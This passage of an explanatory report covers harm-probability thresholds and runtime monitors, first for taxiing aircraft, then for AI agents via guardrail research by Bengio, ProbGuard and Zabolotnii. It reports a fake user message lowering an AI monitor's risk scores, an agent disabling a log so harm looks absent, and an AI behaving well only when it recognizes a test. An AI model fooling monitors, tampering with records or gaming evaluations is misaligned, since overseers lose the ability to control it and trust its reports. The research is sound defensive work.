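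Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify that a simulator is representative enough for each claim based on it. Developers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality with in-the-loop simulation, which includes real components such as the aircraft's own camera or computer. They can also repeat some simulated runs on a real runway and compare the results, including the size of the network's errors and the timing of the alarms.

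A small number of real tests can reveal only large errors in a simulation's estimates. If the simulated miss rate is 1% and the alarm catches all of 50 crossings provoked on a real runway, the real tests alone show only that the miss rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Measuring the size of the position errors gives more information, because every real image provides a measurement, while a miss can occur only in an unsafe case.

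### What approvers ask for

For the most critical aircraft functions, such as flight control, aviation practice requires a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. By the rule above, showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft operating continuously. Approvers therefore also examine the design, the development process and the independence of the safeguards.

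ASTM F3269-21, a 2021 industry standard, covers aircraft that use runtime assurance to limit the behavior of a complex function. According to Brat and Pai, designers must develop the monitor, the switch and the backup as rigorously as the safety analysis requires. The backup's output must be ready at the moment of switching, and exactly one source may control the aircraft at any time. The standard allows the complex function itself to skip the traditional development process but warns against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design.

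Brat and Pai are stricter in their recommendations for NASA, which are preliminary and not binding. They say developers should still assure a function even if a monitor watches it. They also want the monitor and the backup to survive whatever disables that function, and they ask for responses that weigh the consequences of failure against the benefit of success. On thresholds, they ask only that the monitor's accuracy and its rate of interventions suit the danger, and a greater danger may justify more false alarms. They leave the numbers to applicants and regulators.

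In July 2026, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York updated their guidance, which lists in unusual detail how software can fail to recognize that it has left its permitted conditions. When approaching or crossing the boundary of those conditions, from inside or outside, the software can react too early or too late, raise a false alarm or miss the boundary, or stick to its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Developers have to find out which of these errors are dangerous and show that the system copes with them. A safety margin can help, as when a drone permitted to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit.

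The York guidance calls for evidence that test cases cover the safety requirements, the operating conditions, the likely scenarios and rare but dangerous ones. It also recommends UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products that is built around a safety case. It sets no sample sizes, and it lists the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems as an open problem. Developers therefore have to propose their own miss rate, false alarm rate and number of test cases, and persuade an approver that these are sufficient.

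Paul's team, whose report the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored but did not adopt as policy, warns that existing standards may not be adequate for learned components. They propose arguing instead that the product does what its users need, meets its requirements, and does nothing else that is harmful. In their hazard assessment, a filter rejects unfamiliar images to protect the aircraft from wrong steering commands, but this leaves the aircraft with no commands. They rate both wrong commands and missing commands as catastrophic just after touchdown. A system that has no safe way to stop therefore needs as strict a limit on false alarms as on misses.

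The first international process standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In early December 2026 it was still a draft, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of December 31. The same page lists supporting information and examples of use for June 2027, so developers may have the standard months before its explanatory material.

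Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is also moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation. The EU's general AI law requires risk management and accuracy from high-risk systems, but Levy and Perl point out that it sets no numerical limit on risk and does not specify what form the evidence must take. It also leaves aircraft certification largely to aviation law, so the agency's requirements will matter more for a taxiing aircraft.

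### When to validate again

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update to a system or change in its operating conditions. How much work this involves depends on what has changed.

If only the losses change, for example because the airport gets busier and unnecessary stops become more disruptive, the probabilities are as good as before. Engineers need to choose a new threshold, look up its error rates in the existing records and repeat the closed-loop tests. A higher taxiing speed or weaker brakes can make the old look-ahead time too short, in which case engineers also need to check the forecasts. If a faster computer lets the software check every 0.1 s instead of every 0.33 s and the false-alarm rate per check stays the same, independent false alarms become more than three times as frequent.

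Engineers need to repeat all the checks after retraining the network or changing the camera. They can replay old images through a retrained network to find new errors quickly. But a replay cannot show how the aircraft would behave, because the new network would have steered differently and so changed what the camera saw. If the camera is new, the old images may also no longer be representative.

A new airport or season can invalidate a threshold even if the aircraft hasn't changed. Brat and Pai recommend checking that the monitor and the backup operate in the conditions their designers assumed, and recording the monitor's data for later analysis. Those records can show when a threshold needs attention. Suppose validation predicted two false alarms per 1,000 hours, but seven occur in that time. If the prediction were still right and the alarms were independent, the probability of seven or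 more would be only about 0.5%, so engineers should look for a cause. Misses are too rare for such a test, so engineers should investigate each one.

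## Harm-probability thresholds for AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, sending messages or operating other software. Researchers have proposed guarding such agents in much the same way as vehicles. Before each action, separate software called a guardrail estimates the probability that the action will do harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. An agent can usually wait for this estimate, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while its software calculates. However, the harm from deleting a file or sending a message is much harder to define than a distance from the centerline.

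### A bound across competing hypotheses

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder that looks unused, and three hypotheses fit the data so far. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| No program uses the folder | 70% | 0.1% |
| A backup job reads it | 25% | 2% |
| The billing system needs it | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is 3.6%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. But if the billing system needs the folder, the true risk is 60%.

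*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on a cautious but plausible hypothesis instead of the average. In the simplest version, the software multiplies the two percentages in each row and uses the chance of harm from the row with the highest product. Here that is the billing row, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The paper proves that, after enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true risk, but it does not specify how much data is enough. The proof also requires independent observations from an unchanging source, whereas an agent's actions change what it observes next.

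A second version drops that requirement. The software ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses it kept. With $\alpha=4\%$, it keeps all three hypotheses and the guardrail blocks the deletion. With $\alpha=10\%$, it drops the billing hypothesis, the highest remaining chance of harm is 2%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

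Let $\pi$ be the probability of the true hypothesis before any data arrive. If $\alpha<\delta\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail's figure never falls below the true risk, however long the agent runs. The proof tracks $P_t(\text{true})$, the probability of the true hypothesis after $t$ observations. If $p_j(z)$ is the probability of the next observation $z$ under hypothesis $j$, Bayes' rule gives

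$$\frac{1}{P_{t+1}(\text{true})}=\frac{\sum_j P_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{P_t(\text{true})\,p_{\text{true}}(z)}.$$

Observations occur with probability $p_{\text{true}}(z)$, so averaging the updated inverse over them cancels that factor and leaves at most $1/P_t(\text{true})$. The inverse therefore doesn't rise on average, just as a gambler's money doesn't in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. Likewise, the probability that $P_t(\text{true})$ ever falls below $\delta\pi$ is at most $\delta$. While $P_t(\text{true})$ stays above that level, it also exceeds $\alpha$, so the true hypothesis remains on the list.

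The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered and that the software computes every probability exactly. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 1 in 20,000, so even a very improbable hypothesis can block an action.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, but the agent has to learn which features affect the average payout. Any combination of the ten could matter, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for exact calculation. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The team set the limit at roughly the average payout of the best lever in a typical game. The levers with the highest average payouts are therefore the most dangerous, and pulling one whose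 average equals the limit causes an explosion half the time.

The team ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail setting. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious method at settings where the agent can still take many actions.

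A limit that sounds strict for one action can be far too loose for a whole run, as with two-second forecasts on a runway. When the threshold was 10% per action, even a guardrail with access to the true hypothesis allowed many explosions. If every pull carried exactly a 10% risk, 93% of 25-pull games would end in an explosion.

### From the bound to an honest predictor

The same research program has since turned to building the predictor that such a guardrail needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals and can reject another AI's actions when the probability of harm crosses a threshold. Situations with a probability near zero are a problem, because the probability of harm is undefined when the premise is impossible. The proposed remedy is to refuse requests whose premise is too improbable.

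*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for withholding the predictor's own answers. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a specified harmful event if the system releases an answer, and $p_0$ the probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds it when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ge c,$$

where $c$ is the threshold. This measures the increase in the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 10% to 18% both double the odds, so the rule treats them alike, although the second adds about 80 times as much expected harm.

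Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added, the odds would grow 148-fold, for example from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 670. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but does not specify how to divide it among individual answers.

Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use would exceed the second limit. The bound is the share of such predictors among untrained ones of similar accuracy, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way and the training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.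 The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the main concern with the vehicles.

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, proposes experiments on these assumptions in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be technically sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

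### A Markov chain learned from earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, applies probabilistic model checking to agents. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes have passed. Each possible combination of these facts is a state. The software counts how often the agent made each move between states in earlier runs and, as in Laplace's rule, adds one to the count of every possible move.

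During a new run, the software computes the probability that the agent will never reach the forbidden state. If this probability is below the threshold, the software either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's instructions and lets the agent choose again. The table gives results for simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

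| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Stopping runs at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks per unsafe run prevented, so the computed probability was only moderately good at separating unsafe runs from safe ones. Warning the agent at the 90% threshold prevented more unsafe runs than stopping it at the 50% threshold, and lost fewer completed tasks.

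The team also tested the method on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule. The method gave a warning before all seven. With a 30% threshold, it raised no alarms on safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, one of them only 0.01 s. The earliest warning came 38.7 s ahead but required a 70% threshold, at which every safe run also triggered an alarm.

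Wang and colleagues built each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that the driving chains would need 185 to 1,016 runs to give 95% confidence of being within ten percentage points of the true probability. Even that precision is too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects the agent's next move. But an agent that read a misleading message ten steps ago can be in the same state as one that didn't, even if the message still affects what it does next.

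### Permission that a score cannot grant

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) objects to letting a score authorize an action. One vendor's introductory example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for login details scores 0.38 if nothing else about it is suspicious, so it is not quarantined. This is a fault of the weighted sum more than of probability. If such a request is harmful in itself, the probability of harm is at least 85%, whatever the other two signals are.

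Manipulation of risk estimates is a more serious problem for software agents than for systems that rely on cameras, because an attacker can write text specifically to lower a risk score, whereas something like a shadow on a runway misleads a camera by accident. Zabolotnii cites a research system that held back any action to which an AI monitor gave a risk score of 3 out of 10 or higher. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was too low for the system to hold the action back.

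Zabolotnii's alternative is a runtime assurance contract, which specifies:

- which actions the agent may take, which need review and which are forbidden
- which models and tools are eligible for each task
- what happens next after each result, such as a retry, a switch to another component, a referral to a person or a stop
- who is responsible for reviews, how quickly they must respond and how much work they can handle
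- what evidence the system must record at every step
- which mandatory checks, called gates, apply

The agent may act only if the policy selects that step and every applicable gate passes. An unknown result counts as a failure, and a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed gate. For example, if an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list, the system must refresh the list and then refer the order to a clinician. The clinician's approval lapses if the order or the rules change before the agent acts. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the system defers or stops.

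The contract is a policy design that has not been tested in real use. Zabolotnii tried parts of it on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes changes to files. Of 87 changes that the system should have blocked or sent for review, the gates let through seven at first, and none after Zabolotnii revised the checks using the same cases. The weighted sum with the vendor's settings let through 80, but one tuned in hindsight made the same decision as the gates on every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, a weighted sum matches the gates if and only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single signal is enough to block the action.

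An AI model that had not seen the gates then wrote 79 more faulty changes, and both methods let through the same 35. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of these to test errors or to faults that the gates were not meant to catch. The other 16 got through because of real gaps in the checks, which no rule for combining the checks' results can close. The contract is valuable mainly because it lets a high estimated risk take authority away from the agent but does not let a low one grant it.

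### Defining and recording harm

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave people to define the harmful event and describe defining it well as an unsolved problem. Even a precise definition may not be enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that software can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Some policies meet this condition, such as a ban on sending email to addresses outside a fixed list. For the others, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not establish how often such errors would occur in practice.

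Language models' current judgments of harm are also unreliable. *OSGuard* (2026) tested whether models could classify an agent's proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) classified about 60% of the actions correctly.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem for software that learns about harm from records. One hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. No data can distinguish the two while the records are accurate. If the agent then disables the log, the second hypothesis fits the data better, and the action looks harmless under that hypothesis. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both hypotheses under consideration, so the guardrail can still block the first attempt at tampering if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

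### Few failures, recognizable tests and cheap pauses

Conformal calibration needs at least 19 recorded unsafe cases for a 5% miss rate, and developers may have few real failures of a new agent. They can set a threshold on harmless cases instead, but this limits only false alarms. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) set thresholds this way for several guard models, using 71 harmless robot instructions. When the threshold flagged one or two of the 71, each guard missed between 50% and 90% of runs in the hardest group of instructions, where the harm was only implied. A threshold that flagged seven reduced the misses to between 13% and 62%, but it also falsely flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless comparison instructions.

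Test results may also be a poor guide to later behavior. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, warns that an AI system could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something harmful in 1 of 1,000 tasks when it recognizes a test and in 1 of 100 otherwise, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% rate in real use. The error would carry over to a Markov chain or a threshold based on those tests. Bengio proposes evaluating each proposed action during operation, although the estimator would still need a source of information about harm.

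Engineers can partly compensate for this with a low threshold, because pausing an agent often costs little. If asking a person costs \$1 and prevents 90% of the expected loss from a \$100,000 mistake, then under the expected-loss rule the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 90,000. But confirming that the risk is below that threshold would take about 270,000 cases without a failure, and a threshold that low could produce more requests than reviewers can handle, as happened with Waymo's taxis in San Francisco.

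Pausing can also be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues assume in their withholding rule that doing nothing is the conservative choice, and note that other situations need a separate analysis. For example, a guardrail that halts the household agent halfway through cooking could leave the stove on with nobody in the kitchen.
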